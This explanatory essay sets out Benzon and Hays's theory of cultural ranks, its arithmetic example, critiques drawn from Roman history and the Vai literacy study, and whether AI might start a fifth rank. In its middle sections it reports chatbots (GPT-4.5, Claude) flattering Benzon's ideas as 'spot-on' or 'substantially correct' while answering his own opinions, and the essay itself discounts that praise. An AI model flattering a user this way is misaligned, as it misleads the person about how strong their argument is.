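# Bill Benzon's theory of cultural ranks and its application to AI

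## How the theory of cultural ranks works, with arithmetic as the example

The theory of cultural ranks is an account of how human thinking has changed over tens of thousands of years. Bill Benzon, a literary scholar trained in cognitive science, and David Hays, a computational linguist, developed it. They argue that human culture has so far passed through four levels, called ranks, each of which began when people found a new way of handling abstract ideas. The four ranks are based on speech, writing, calculation and computation. Benzon now argues that artificial intelligence may help bring about a fifth.

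Benzon and Hays talked about ranks in Buffalo in the 1970s and later in New York City, Benzon recalls in a post on his blog New Savanna, *We’ve run through 4 cultural ranks, are we ready for 5?* (2020). Their sketch from August 1981, which Benzon posted in *Table of Cultural Ranks from August1981, A Five-Fold View* (2026), had five columns, but they could not describe the fifth rank to their own satisfaction and left it out of their published work. In 1988 they published "Principles and Development of Natural Intelligence", on how the brain processes information, and in 1990 the founding paper of the theory, "The Evolution of Cognition". During the 1990s Hays extended the scheme to technology and the expressive arts, and Benzon to music and storytelling. Other scholars had long written about the importance of writing and mathematics. Benzon says in *Lecture Three* (2023) that he and Hays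 added an account of the underlying mental capacities.

### Process, mechanism and medium

A process, a mechanism and a medium define each rank. Benzon explains on New Savanna (2018) that the process is a general mode of thought, the mechanism is the conceptual device typical of that mode, and the medium is the physical material outside the head on which the device operates.

| Rank | Process | Mechanism | Medium |
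|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstraction | Metaphor | Speech |
| 2 | Rationalization | Metalingual definition | Writing |
| 3 | Theory | Algorithm | Calculation |
| 4 | Model | Control | Computation |

Metaphor is the oldest device, and it needs only speech. Someone who says that anger is a fire uses something visible to understand something invisible. Like a fire, anger can flare up, be fed by other people, and burn out.

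A metalingual definition uses words to fix the meaning of another word. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, the speakers consider whether justice means giving back what one owes. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has lost his mind since lending it. Once a definition is written down, readers can look for counterexamples like this one.

An algorithm is a procedure that spells out every step and reliably gives the right answer. Schoolchildren learn algorithms for adding, multiplying and dividing. A scientist can use such procedures to state a general law and work out what it implies for a particular case, such as a falling stone. This is roughly what Benzon and Hays mean by theory.

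Control determines which procedure runs and when. A payroll program works down a list of employees, applies one formula to people on hourly pay and another to people on salaries, and halts at the end of the list. The "if", "next" and "halt" instructions are control, separate from the arithmetic that calculates the pay. Programmers use the same kinds of instructions to build models. For example, they can simulate an imaginary population of foxes and rabbits month by month, then change the model and run it again.

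Reflective abstraction links one rank to the next. Benzon and Hays take the term from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who used it for the mental growth of children. It means making the tools of earlier thought into objects of thought, so that the new thinker "can think about what the old thinker thought with". For example, a philosopher with a text to hand can ask what the word "justice" means instead of only using it. This process also explains the order of the ranks, since nobody can examine a tool that does not yet exist. It fits a pattern that Benzon and Hays see in the historical record, in which the medium of each new rank first appears in the rank before. Writing appeared in Rank 1 cultures and became the medium of Rank 2, and calculation in the strict sense appeared in Rank 2 and became the medium of Rank 3.

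A culture gets its rank from the most advanced way of thinking used by a group large enough to run its affairs, even if that group is a minority. A country counts as Rank 3 when its engineers, merchants and officials calculate, even if most of its farmers cannot do long division. Older ways of thinking persist inside the newer ones, so a physicist at Rank 4 still uses metaphors, defines terms and does arithmetic.

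Benzon describes all this as the joint evolution of mind and culture. In a guide to the theory first written in 2003, he says that mental processes need culture to support them and in turn make new culture possible. He thinks the units of culture that people pass on are public things, such as artifacts and behavior, whereas most writers on "memes" place them inside brains. With numerals, for example, a child sees them on paper and learns to use them, and adults with that skill produce the ledgers and textbooks from which the next children learn. Over generations, minds come to work differently, although brains need not change biologically.

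### From written sums to the clockwork universe

Arithmetic is the example that Benzon and Hays worked out most fully. In place notation, a digit's position determines its value, so we can multiply 47 by 36 one digit at a time. Six times 7 is 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. Six times 4 is 24, and adding the 4 gives 28, so the first line is 282. The 3 in 36 stands for thirty, so the second line starts with a 0 in the units place. Three times 7 is 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. Three times 4 is 12, and adding the 2 gives 14, so the second line is 1,410. The two lines add up to 1,692. Anyone who knows the products of the digits and the rule for carrying can multiply numbers of any length this way without having to decide what to do next.

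Roman numerals show size by the choice of letter. *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, by De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, compares Arabic digits with the additive form of Roman numerals, in which 47 is XXXXVII and 36 is XXXVI. You can multiply these on paper by multiplying each letter of one number by each letter of the other, 35 pairs in all, using facts such as "X times V is L", and then combining the results into MDCLXXXXII. Larger and larger numbers need new letters. In practice Romans calculated with counters on a board and used the numerals to record the result. The columns of a counting board already work by place value, so the difference between Rome and early modern Europe is smaller than you would expect from the numerals. But written arithmetic can leave a record of the steps, which a counting board does not keep.

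It matters to Benzon and Hays that the steps of a calculation are visible. In the passages of their 1990 paper that Benzon reprints in New Savanna's *Arithmetic in Early Modern England* (2024), they call algorithms the first fully codified procedures for handling information. Writing drew attention to language without showing how language works, whereas a person looking at a long multiplication sees the whole computation. This is also why Benzon considers arithmetic more important than the printing press, which is more often credited with starting the modern era. He says printing spread ideas faster, but a printed book gave a thinker no tools for thinking that a hand-copied book lacked.

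The procedures came from India. Al-Khwarizmi, whose name is the origin of the word "algorithm", collected them around 825, and Leonardo Fibonacci explained them effectively to Europeans in 1202. According to the magazine Electra, the medieval word *algorismus* marked the shift from the additive Roman system to the positional one.

Northern Europe, meanwhile, had machinery. Benzon and Hays describe classical antiquity as a static world that knew the wheel but had little practical use for mechanism. They then point to a medieval sawmill that pushed the log while turning the blade, which they call the first machine with two coordinated motions. They argue that Europe's machines would not have changed the picture of nature without the abstract procedure that India had developed, and that the procedure would not have done so in India, where machines were disregarded. Once the two came together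 in one place, people could see that a machine and a sum both go through a fixed sequence of states, each of which determines the next. They could then use the machine as a metaphor for the whole universe. Benzon and Hays note that Chinese craftsmen had built clockworks by the eleventh century, but nobody in China came to think of the universe as clockwork.

The argument is attractive, but much of it is inference. Galileo's discovery that force changes acceleration fits it, since the discovery concerns motion in time, but this is not evidence that anyone moved from written sums to clockwork. Benzon and Hays also say that they do not know where the European sense of mechanism came from.

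Benzon restated the claim in New Savanna's *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (2026), a dialogue with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, where he called decimal arithmetic "all but a logical requirement" for getting beyond Rank 2, though probably not sufficient without the idea of mechanism. Claude wrote in the same dialogue that zero completes the place system, so that the procedure has no exceptions and a machine can carry it out. In the sum above, for example, 1,410 would look the same as 141 without a sign for the empty place.

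### Gödel, Turing and the algorithm as an object of study

People used algorithms for several centuries before asking, in the 1930s, what an algorithm is. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel assigned a code number to every formula in a formal system of arithmetic, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a statement that, if the system is consistent, is true but cannot be proved within it. Five years later Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He also described a universal machine, in outline a stored-program computer, that can follow any other such machine's table. This work led to the Church-Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common form of the thesis, which is that a Turing machine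 can carry out every effective computation.

Benzon and Hays see Turing's explanation of the algorithm as a pure form of reflective abstraction. They wrote in 1990 that people in Rank 3 cultures had invented and used algorithms, but "Turing explained what an algorithm was". To do so, he had to think explicitly about the control of events in time, and control is the Rank 4 mechanism.

In the 2026 dialogue, Claude goes too far in treating Gödel's coding as a direct consequence of place notation. Gödel coded formulas as products of powers of prime numbers, which are the same numbers in Arabic digits, Roman numerals or notches on a stick, so his theorem does not depend on the notation. Benzon's "all but a logical requirement" is more defensible as the historical claim that, without a convenient written arithmetic, Europe would probably not have developed the mathematics in which Gödel's question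 could arise. Claude opens its reply by calling Benzon's argument powerful and substantially correct, but this is little independent support because Claude was answering Benzon and working from his account.

### Why Rome had no industrial revolution

Benzon has also applied the arithmetic case to economic history. In New Savanna's *Why didn’t Rome have an industrial revolution?* (2025), he discusses an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok with Claude 3.5. Benzon wrote the introduction and prompts, and Claude wrote the replies. As Claude summarises the essay, Tabarrok considers several explanations. One is that Rome lacked Britain's coal and textile industry, but Rome had access to coal, some of it in Britain. Another is that the Romans lacked key devices such as the spinning wheel and the mechanical clock, which leaves unexplained why they did not invent them. A third is that slaves made machines pointless,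 yet the slaveholding American South adopted the cotton gin. Tabarrok settles on culture, and suggests that a printing press might have been enough to change it.

Benzon agrees that the Romans lacked the necessary ideas, but he rejects the claim that the printing press would have solved this. He says the Romans could not conceive of a clockwork universe. They "may well have had the craft skills", but people who believe that spirits run the natural world will not try to build engines that supply their own power. He adds that the steam locomotive must have been the first inanimate thing anyone saw move across land by itself, which is why people used phrases like "iron horse".

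The Roman evidence fits this account less neatly. Tabarrok, quoted by Claude, lists sawmills, pumps, bellows and ore hammers driven by Roman water power, which is hard to reconcile with the 1990 paper's statement that the ancients tried water mills but didn't use them much. Some Romans also explained nature without spirits. In the first century BC, Lucretius attributed wind and thunder to the movement of atoms and wrote of the *machina mundi*, the machine or fabric of the world, an idea Benzon dates to the thirteenth century. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device for predicting the positions of the Sun and Moon, was lost in a shipwreck in the same century as Lucretius. None of this amounts to a general mechanical philosophy, so Benzon could still be right about the culture as a whole.

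The industrial revolution began in Britain, although Galileo's Italy and Descartes's France also had place notation and mechanical pictures of nature. Rank 3 thinking can therefore be at most one of its conditions, and coal may be another. When Benzon asks what evidence would decide between his hypothesis and Tabarrok's, Claude proposes reading Roman technical writers such as Vitruvius to see how they explain why a device works. Benzon agrees that this would be more informative than an inventory of machines. The post doesn't include such a reading, so the Roman case so far illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

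### The dates, and the missing cause

Benzon's guide puts the emergence of the four ranks at roughly 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 years ago. Each interval is a tenth of the one before, and he remarks that a reader will soon wonder what began five years ago. He does not think the intervals can keep shrinking, because people need time to get beyond the system of thought they grew up in before they can develop a new one.

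The factor of ten depends on which events one dates. Five thousand years is about right for writing, but the abstract of *The Evolution of Cognition* (Hays and Benzon 2006, a reprint of the 1990 paper) places the first rationalization in ancient Greece, about half as long ago. Place notation is much older than 500 years. The 1990 paper traces the origins of Rank 4 to the logic and science of the late nineteenth century, well before the guide's "50 years ago". Benzon calls the sequence crude and says the periods are not his own. Historians already treat writing, the Renaissance and the early twentieth century as turning points, and he credits the general scheme to Walter Wiora's *The Four Ages of Music* (1965). He and Hays contributed the match between those periods and particular mental mechanisms.

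The match describes each rank well enough, but it doesn't explain why a culture moves from one to the next. In his guide, Benzon calls much of the work descriptive and says that rank theory, as it stands, explains little about how culture changes. He turns to theories that model culture on Darwinian variation and selection, and asks what made people prefer one way of thinking to another, but he does not have an answer. Reflective abstraction explains why calculation had to come before the theory of computation, but not why anyone took that step, or why it happened in one place and not in another.

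### Older stage theories and the Vai

A theory that sorts cultures into numbered levels has uncomfortable precedents. In a lecture on the anthropologist Jack Goody, Levinson traces the contrast between "modern" and "primitive" thought through Durkheim, Lévy-Bruhl and Lévi-Strauss to the Soviet psychologists. Luria recalls in *The Making of Mind* that Lévy-Bruhl thought nonliterate people "prelogical" and indifferent to contradiction. Piaget's theory of child development also offers doubtful support, since problems arise when scholars apply it to whole societies, as Overmann notes in *Strange and Wonderful* when discussing the history of number. Anthropologists once credited literacy with driving mental and social development, but *Literacy* (2021), in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, describes how they later turned to studying what reading and writing mean in particular societies.

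Unlike Lévy-Bruhl, Benzon and Hays hold that abstraction is universal and that the ranks reflect the tools a culture has, not differences in people's biology. But their ranks still form a single ascending sequence, in which people learn to reason from definitions at the rank associated with writing, a claim that can be tested.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole ran something close to the right test in Liberia between 1973 and 1978. Most people learn to read at school, so the effects of literacy and schooling are hard to tell apart. The Vai, a coastal people, had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. They taught it to one another at home and used it mostly to write letters. LCHC's *Chapter 3*, a history of the project by Cole's laboratory, reports that about 20 percent of the Vai were literate in this script, 16 percent had some Arabic from religious study, and 6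 percent could read English, which they had learned in school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare readers who had never been to school with people who couldn't read and with people who had been to school.

In the first round, described in *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978), more than 700 adults answered questionnaires and took tests. The tests included the sorting and reasoning tasks that other psychologists had used to argue that literacy produces abstract thought. Schooling improved the scores, but knowing the Vai script made no significant difference. The second round tested awareness of language itself by asking people to define words, reason from syllogisms and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Readers of Vai did slightly better on some of these tasks, most consistently on grammar, but had no general advantage.

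For the third round, Scribner and Cole based their tasks on how the Vai used their script. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, face to face and in a dictated letter, to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave much fuller instructions and usually began by saying what kind of game it was, just as Vai letter writers begin by stating their purpose. In another task, advanced readers were better than everyone else at understanding spoken sentences broken into single syllables. This makes sense because the script runs syllables together without spaces, so readers have to try out pronunciations until they recognize words. Advanced readers had no such advantage when similar sentences were presented word by word.

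The full account appeared in 1981 as *The Psychology of Literacy*. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, writes that the study found localized changes in cognitive skill, and that living in a town was the only factor consistently linked to sorting objects by category.

This matters for Rank 2 because the theory says that Rank 2 thinking works by defining words, with writing as the medium. Among the Vai, writing did not bring that mechanism with it. Benzon and Hays could fairly reply that a rank belongs to a culture, and that the Vai used their script for letters, funeral gifts and business records, not for a body of philosophical or legal argument. Scribner and Cole themselves warn against confusing the effects of literacy over history with its effects on an individual alive today, and they expect broader skills where writing has many and varied uses. Their study is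 also limited as evidence about literacy in general. *Does reading make you smarter?*, a later paper on verbal intelligence, complains that the most extreme interpretations of the 1981 results spread through the field without any new data. Still, if writing is only one ingredient of Rank 2, the theory needs to name the others, and it still lacks an account of causes.

A second defence, from New Savanna's *Cultural Ranks Revisited* (2026), concerns timing. ChatGPT wrote the post that February from a discussion with Benzon. It distinguishes emergence, when a few people first think in a new way, from saturation, when most of a population does, and puts generations or even centuries between the two. Arithmetic supports the distinction. Fibonacci's book dates from 1202, but in 1662 Samuel Pepys, a Cambridge graduate who helped run the English navy, was learning his multiplication tables at the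 age of 29. The post's own examples are political. It reads Elizabeth I's 1559 speech on marriage, in which she called herself already bound to her kingdom, as an early case of Rank 3 self-command, and the US Constitution as a Rank 3 design for a population not yet ready for it.

The distinction answers the objection that many people in a Rank 3 society do not think in a Rank 3 way, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove. ChatGPT writes that people's shaky grasp, even today, of the difference between a person and an office is "exactly what the theory predicts", yet a firm grasp would have fit the theory equally well. For delay to count as evidence, Benzon would have to say beforehand how long saturation should take and how to measure it. He would also have to specify what is spreading. The 1990 paper bases Rank 3 on the algorithm, which researchers can look for in account books,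 but the 2026 post bases it on "ego control", the ability to entertain a thought without acting on it, which is much harder to find in an archive.

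## Whether AI begins a fifth rank: neural networks, economics and mathematics

Benzon and Hays left the fifth rank out of their published theory. Benzon has returned to the question several times, and his answer has changed with the technology.

### From metagramming to Factor Ω

They first looked for the fifth rank in computer programming. One row of the August 1981 table lists place notation for Rank 3, computer code for Rank 4 and "Network", apparently for Rank 5. Benzon guesses on New Savanna that they meant semantic networks, which represent a concept by its links to other concepts. He adds that today the word could almost mean an artificial neural network.

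They also had a more definite proposal, which they called metagramming. The US Air Force paid for six months' work on it in 1980, and *Metagram Software* (Hays and Benzon 1981) presented it as a cure for software that came late, cost too much and was full of errors. A bare computer follows simple instructions, such as "add these two numbers". One level up, programmers name a pattern of instructions and use it as a function. Hays, who wrote the main text, wanted to add models built from patterns of functions, and further levels above those. At each level, a program called an executive would connect the abstract terms to the simpler ones below. Metagramming was the art of making and assembling executives, using a standard form that the programmer would fill in. Hays also imagined a system that would adjust its own purposes to circumstances, so that people would interact with it instead of controlling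 it, which sounds more like today's AI agents than the software of 1981.

Benzon explains in *Metagram Software* (New Savanna, 2017) that Hays took arithmetic as his model. Hays thought programming was where calculation had been before Arabic numerals, when educated adults worked out each sum as a separate case. A better notation might help ordinary programmers as place notation had helped schoolchildren. Benzon says he doesn't know whether Hays was right, and he finds the report's confidence "rather breath-taking". In a note on his own appendix, he asks whether machine learning, which did not exist in its present form in 1981, might have a part in the scheme.

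Metagramming was therefore defined as a programming technique, but not as a way of thinking that a whole culture could adopt. The 1981 report comes closest to describing such a way of thinking in a page of speculation. Hays wrote that a technologist works from a table of facts, while a scientist has a law that generates the table. A modern thinker knows that different methods will extract different laws from the same facts, and so has lost the scientist's certainty. People at the next level would have a rule for choosing among the methods. Hays and Benzon thought that the next change might already be in progress, since the intervals between earlier changes had become much shorter.

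The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others expected a "Singularity", when machines would surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Benzon (2014) calls this just another rank, and says that further ranks are possible but not inevitable. He argues in New Savanna's *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017), first posted in 2014, that if a singularity is a change that people living before it cannot imagine, history already contains several. For example, nobody in the ninth century could have imagined a steam locomotive.

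Benzon doubted that superintelligent computers would arrive soon, if ever. He argued that speed does not produce new concepts, so a machine limited to Aristotle's physics would still be limited to it however fast it ran. Since nobody knew how to program the missing concepts into it, the machine would have to start with an infant's experience of the physical world and work up through the ranks. He expected the fifth rank to come instead from researchers who grew up with systems that combine hand-written knowledge and statistical learning. They would begin to think about their teachers' tools, and then build something new.

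Later events have weakened part of this argument. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learned mostly from text, without anything like an infancy, and have since settled open problems in mathematics. Text by people at all four ranks evidently gave them much of what Benzon thought a machine would have to build from scratch. His point about speed has held up better, because solving a problem with existing concepts is different from inventing a new kind of concept.

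In September 2020 Benzon drew the history of Rank 4 as a growth curve. He describes it on New Savanna as beginning with statistical thermodynamics and evolutionary biology in the late nineteenth century, climbing into the 1950s and then leveling off. Computing since the 1950s belongs to the plateau, where a culture consolidates what it has worked out. Benzon connects the plateau with the slow economic growth that has worried economists such as Tyler Cowen. AI starts on the plateau and reaches partway up the next curve. He calls whatever makes that climb possible "Factor Ω".

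The name "Factor Ω" adds little, because Benzon says it is what Hays was looking for when he talked of metagramming, and that he still doesn't know what metagramming is. He doesn't simply equate Factor Ω with AI, which he describes as a collection of techniques and not one thing like speech or writing. Yet he was "pretty sure" that a fifth rank was coming, unless the world order collapsed first. He gives no reason why these should be the only two possibilities, when a plateau could also continue.

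### The forecast of May 2025

By 2025 Benzon considered that third outcome possible. In New Savanna's *The ultimate import of current machine learning technology* (2025), he writes that AI "may well enable Rank 5 cultural developments", but that this is not inevitable and we might get stuck. He says one of the key steps is to understand how the models work inside. Engineers choose a neural network's design and training method, but the training sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Nobody can tell why the network gave a particular answer just by reading those numbers.

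Benzon suggested to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, that explaining neural networks would take profound and perhaps new mathematics, which would also help to explain the brain. He then said that although most work on neural networks has commercial aims, the intellectual tools it produces may bring the greater benefit in the long run. GPT-4.5 called the first idea "spot-on" and the second profound, and expanded both into lists. It also added the suggestion that category theory might help and the comparison with Newton's calculus. This praise is not evidence for the forecast, since GPT-4.5 was responding to opinions Benzon had just given it.

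Benzon links neural networks to brains because both can handle the same texts and images, and the simplest assumption, in his view, is that they share some abstract structure. This is a fair starting point for research, but very different methods can produce similar results. A slide rule, for example, multiplies 47 by 36 by adding two lengths, so nobody could learn long multiplication by studying one.

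The forecast does fit the theory in one respect, since studying how a network works turns a tool into an object of thought, which is what reflective abstraction means. But the theory also requires a process, a mechanism and a medium, and Benzon doesn't explicitly identify any of them in the 2025 post. The process might be explaining systems that nobody designed in detail. The mechanism would presumably be the new mathematics, which doesn't exist yet. Neural networks could be the medium, but they would be a strange one. In the 2014 essay, Benzon says the medium matters because it lets a sizable group of people learn the new thinking as a routine skill. Written arithmetic did this by showing pupils every step of a sum, whereas a trained network's computation is hidden.

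In April 2026 Benzon wrote that his conversations with chatbots had given him a way of thinking about Rank 5, but he set it aside for the time being. That year he also proposed Miriam Yevick's 1975 paper on two kinds of computing as an example of fifth-rank thought.

### Diamonds, water and 360,000 factors

Benzon saw economics as a discipline that might be changing rank now. In March 2026 he started writing about Cowen's new monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, which is about marginalism, the idea that the value of a good depends on the next unit rather than the total. The standard example is the puzzle of why water, which we need to live, costs almost nothing while diamonds, which we could do without, are expensive. People with running water would use one more bucket to wash the car, so they will pay very little for it. Diamonds are scarce,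 so one more is still worth a lot. In a desert, where water is scarce too, someone dying of thirst would trade a diamond for a bucket of water.

William Stanley Jevons built the marginal idea into a mathematical theory in 1871, and Cowen wonders why it took so long. In *Welcome to Reality, Tyler; the AI's got your number* (New Savanna, 2026), Benzon replies that ideas have prerequisites. By the end of sixth grade he could add columns of long numbers, which he bets Plato and Aquinas could not do because they didn't have Arabic numerals. This may help to explain why the Greeks had no economics, but it doesn't explain the later delay. Benzon quotes Cowen, who finds the marginal idea fully formed in Galileo and in seventeenth-century Spanish theologians, about two hundred years before Jevons. Benzon could say that the idea had emerged but not yet spread, but he would still have to explain why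 it spread so slowly.

Cowen now thinks that intuitions like the one about diamonds are losing their value, and one of his examples comes from finance. Economists have long tried to explain why some stocks earn more than others with a handful of "factors". Each factor is a portfolio built on some characteristic of companies, such as their size. The three-factor model of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French gives each stock a weight in a combined portfolio:

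weight = c₁ × market + c₂ × size + c₃ × value

"Market" is the stock's share of the whole market, and "value" is the company's book value relative to its market price. The researcher only has to estimate the three numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ from past returns.

Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *APT or “AIPT”?*, tried the opposite approach. They took 130 known characteristics of US stocks and used a neural network to turn them into as many as 360,000 new ones, each a nonlinear combination of the originals. Every new characteristic defines a factor with its own coefficient:

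weight = λ₁S₁ + λ₂S₂ + … + λₚSₚ

The researchers estimated the coefficients from only 360 months of returns, so the largest model had 1,000 factors for every month of data. According to traditional statistics, such a model should fit chance patterns in past data and fail on new data. To limit this, the researchers shrank the coefficients toward zero, and they judged the model by returns outside the training data. Its pricing errors were 54.8 percent smaller than those of a six-factor version of the Fama-French model. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 3.7, compared with 0.8 for the six-factor model.

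Cowen asks what intuitions 360,000 factors could possibly support. The researchers chose that number, and the network made all the factors from 130 familiar characteristics. But when Didisheim and colleagues simplified the model by replacing the factors with fewer combinations that capture most of their joint movement, performance dropped significantly. They also explain why, with so little data for each factor, even a correctly specified method cannot recover the true model. The coefficients are therefore useful for predicting stock returns, but they do not show what causes them.

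There may still be something in the model to understand. In a revised version of the paper, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025) report that the model's returns also forecast the wider economy. An annual return one standard deviation higher predicts a rise of roughly 3 percent in industrial production over three years.

Benzon writes on New Savanna (2026) that this example threw him "through a loop". It fits the view he and Hays published in 1990 that the world is complex at every level and that Western science has been wrong to expect something simple underneath. But the failure of one method of simplification doesn't prove that no simple description exists. A physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, and nobody would find these quantities by picking out the most important molecules. If economists found something comparable in the pricing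 model, they would have a new intuition in the sense Benzon needs.

His blog does express this hope, but in ChatGPT's words. In June 2026 he published a summary he had asked it to write after a long conversation about stocks, films and novels. ChatGPT wrote that the new models "may help us build new intuitions", and compared them to the telescopes and microscopes that revealed new physical objects. Benzon had discussed a similar comparison that March in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), where he asks how a language model can be a way of understanding language when nobody understands the model. The chatbot attached to Cowen's book answered that such models are more like a telescope than like Newton's mechanics, and Benzon pointed out that this is a much weaker claim.

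Traders may already be working without the missing intuitions. Cowen commented on the finance paper in Marginal Revolution's *The dominance of large factor models in finance* (2024), saying it was less news to traders at the frontier than to academics. If he is right, professionals can use such models routinely before anybody has a theory of them, though that practice alone would not amount to a new rank.

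### Cowen as the Tycho Brahe of economics

In the sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets more accurately than anyone before him. In his model, the Sun went around the Earth and the other planets went around the Sun. Johannes Kepler, his former assistant, later used Brahe's measurements to show that the planets, including the Earth, move around the Sun in ellipses.

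Benzon told Marge, his name for the chatbot for Cowen's book, that Cowen is "the Tycho Brahe of economics". Marge supplied most of the details of the comparison. It compared Cowen's grant program, Emergent Ventures, to Brahe's research island of Hven, and said that Cowen is gathering people and ideas for someone else to turn into a theory he can't quite reach himself. In his post of June 18, 2026, Benzon says that Brahe took part in the shift from a Rank 2 to a Rank 3 picture of the solar system, and that Cowen is taking part in a shift from Rank 4 economics to a possible Rank 5 economics that "doesn't quite exist yet". He also uses the comparison to explain that such shifts take decades or even centuries, since his work with Hays can give the impression that a culture jumps from one rank to the next.

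The comparison with Brahe makes Cowen's position easier to picture, but we recognize Brahe as a transitional figure only because Kepler came after him, and economics has no equivalent of Kepler so far. Marge's explanation that Brahe failed because his intuitions belonged to the older rank is also too simple. Brahe had a good empirical reason to doubt that the Earth moves, since he could not detect the small yearly shift in the positions of the stars that its motion should cause. The shift was too small for him to detect because the stars were much farther away than he thought.

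Earlier astronomers had improved their predictions by adding more and more circles, and Kepler replaced the circles with one curve for each planet. The finance paper's pricing model, which gets better with every added factor, looks more like the older astronomy. This doesn't refute Benzon, who places Cowen before the breakthrough. But if the comparison holds, the 360,000 factors are the data for a simpler theory that someone still has to find.

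### Mathematical results and the question of understanding

Mathematics is a harder test because a correct proof stays correct, whereas a pricing model can stop working next year. Software can also check proofs. In July 2026 AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when a polynomial transformation can be reversed. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that by the time he woke up, the proof had been checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude made a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers.

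A proof that a computer can check may still teach a human reader very little. This complicates Benzon and Hays's claim that being able to see every step in arithmetic gave people a new understanding of procedure. A Lean proof also shows every step. It seems that visible steps are enough for checking a result, but that people can understand it only if the steps are also few enough, or well enough organized, to follow.

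Mathematicians can learn from some AI results. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem about primes had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide. People can also rewrite a proof to make it easier to follow. Anthropic released Claude's paper on primes with an informal note that states the proof more concisely.

Others see understanding as the work that remains for people. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says that the models are weak at knowing why they are doing something and have no broader agenda. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, suggests that mathematicians may spend more time setting directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas are deep.

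Benzon does not appear to have written about these results, which came after his June post, so the comparison with his forecast is this report's own. His theory defines a rank by how people think, and a theorem that they can verify but not follow doesn't change how they think. By that standard, even the solution of a famous problem is not evidence of a fifth rank. It doesn't count against one either, because in the 1981 report Hays and Benzon describe a pattern in which an invention creates something that existing ideas can't explain, and new ways of thinking come later. Steam engines fit this pattern well. They had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot's 1824 study of them led toward thermodynamics.

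Like the distinction between emergence and saturation, this pattern can be used to excuse any delay. Understanding the new proofs would not settle the matter either, since mathematicians have always learned new ideas in number theory. To meet Benzon's 2025 forecast, people would need an explanation of how the models work that gives them new tools for thinking. Along with the result on primes, Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the proof. That might help mathematicians reuse the method, but it is the model's own account, and checking it against what happened inside the network would take the kind of mathematics that Benzon is still waiting for.

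## Miriam Yevick's 1975 paper as an example of fifth-rank thinking

Benzon's most definite example of fifth-rank thought is Miriam Yevick's "Holographic or Fourier Logic", a mathematical paper about holograms published in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 1975. Yevick fled Belgium as a teenager, took a doctorate in mathematics at MIT in 1947 and taught at Rutgers University. The paper compares two ways of identifying an object. Sequential processing works step by step on separate symbols, as when someone describes a figure in words. Holographic processing matches a whole pattern at once, which is closer to how we recognize a face.

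### What Yevick argued

A hologram is a photographic record of how light from an object interferes with a second beam. It can also work as a filter for recognizing patterns. A lens splits the image of a new pattern into its Fourier components, which are wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine. The light then passes through the hologram of a stored pattern, and a second lens focuses it into spots. A bright, sharp spot means a match. The optics test every position of the pattern at the same time.

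Benzon reprints the paper's abstract on the forum LessWrong, in *Miriam Yevick on why both symbols and networks are necessary*. In the abstract, Yevick offers "a tentative model" in which the objects are patterns on transparencies and the two basic operations are recording a hologram and filtering. She uses these operations to define holographic versions of logical ideas such as identity and containment. She argues that a logic that defines objects by their associations is closer to seeing than a description in strings of symbols is. She does not mention in the abstract a proof that every mind or computer needs both symbols and networks.

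Yevick put the comparison most plainly in 1978, in a published comment on an article by the philosopher John Haugeland. The patterns she compared there are thin white shapes on a black background. A rectangle takes few words to describe but produces a blurred spot in holographic matching, so a description identifies it more readily. Holographic matching works better for a Chinese character, which takes many words to describe but produces a sharp spot.

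A row of seven cells can illustrate the point, although the example is not Yevick's. Each cell either lets light through (1) or blocks it (0). We lay a copy of the row over the original, shift the copy by some number of cells, and count the places where two 1s overlap.

| Cells shifted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bar, 1111000 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
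| Scattered dots, 1100101 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both patterns score 4 when the copy lies exactly on the original. The bar still scores 3 when the copy is one cell off, which corresponds to a blurred spot. The scattered dots never score more than 1 in a wrong position, so their peak is sharper. But the bar is easier to describe, and increasingly so as the patterns grow, since one phrase is enough for a bar of a thousand cells and a thousand scattered dots normally take a thousand numbers.

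Yevick's rule is a good guide to rectangles and written characters, but a pattern can have both a short description and a sharp spot if formulas count as descriptions. Suppose we number 101 dots from k = 0 to k = 100 and put each one at position 202k + r, where r is the remainder after dividing k² by 101. No two pairs of dots are then the same distance apart, so the pattern scores 101 in the right position and at most 1 in any other, even though one line is enough to describe it.

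Yevick did say in 1978 that both modes are necessary, but she was writing about communication and formal mathematics. She pointed out that Gödel's proof treats numerals both as shapes that a reader recognizes on sight and as objects built by repeating a step. She also cited Hans Freudenthal, who designed a language for messages to other worlds and found that he had to show some things directly, such as the number n, which he introduced by sending n peeps. These are philosophical arguments from examples and do not follow from the behavior of the optical filter.

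### From holograms to a definition of intelligence

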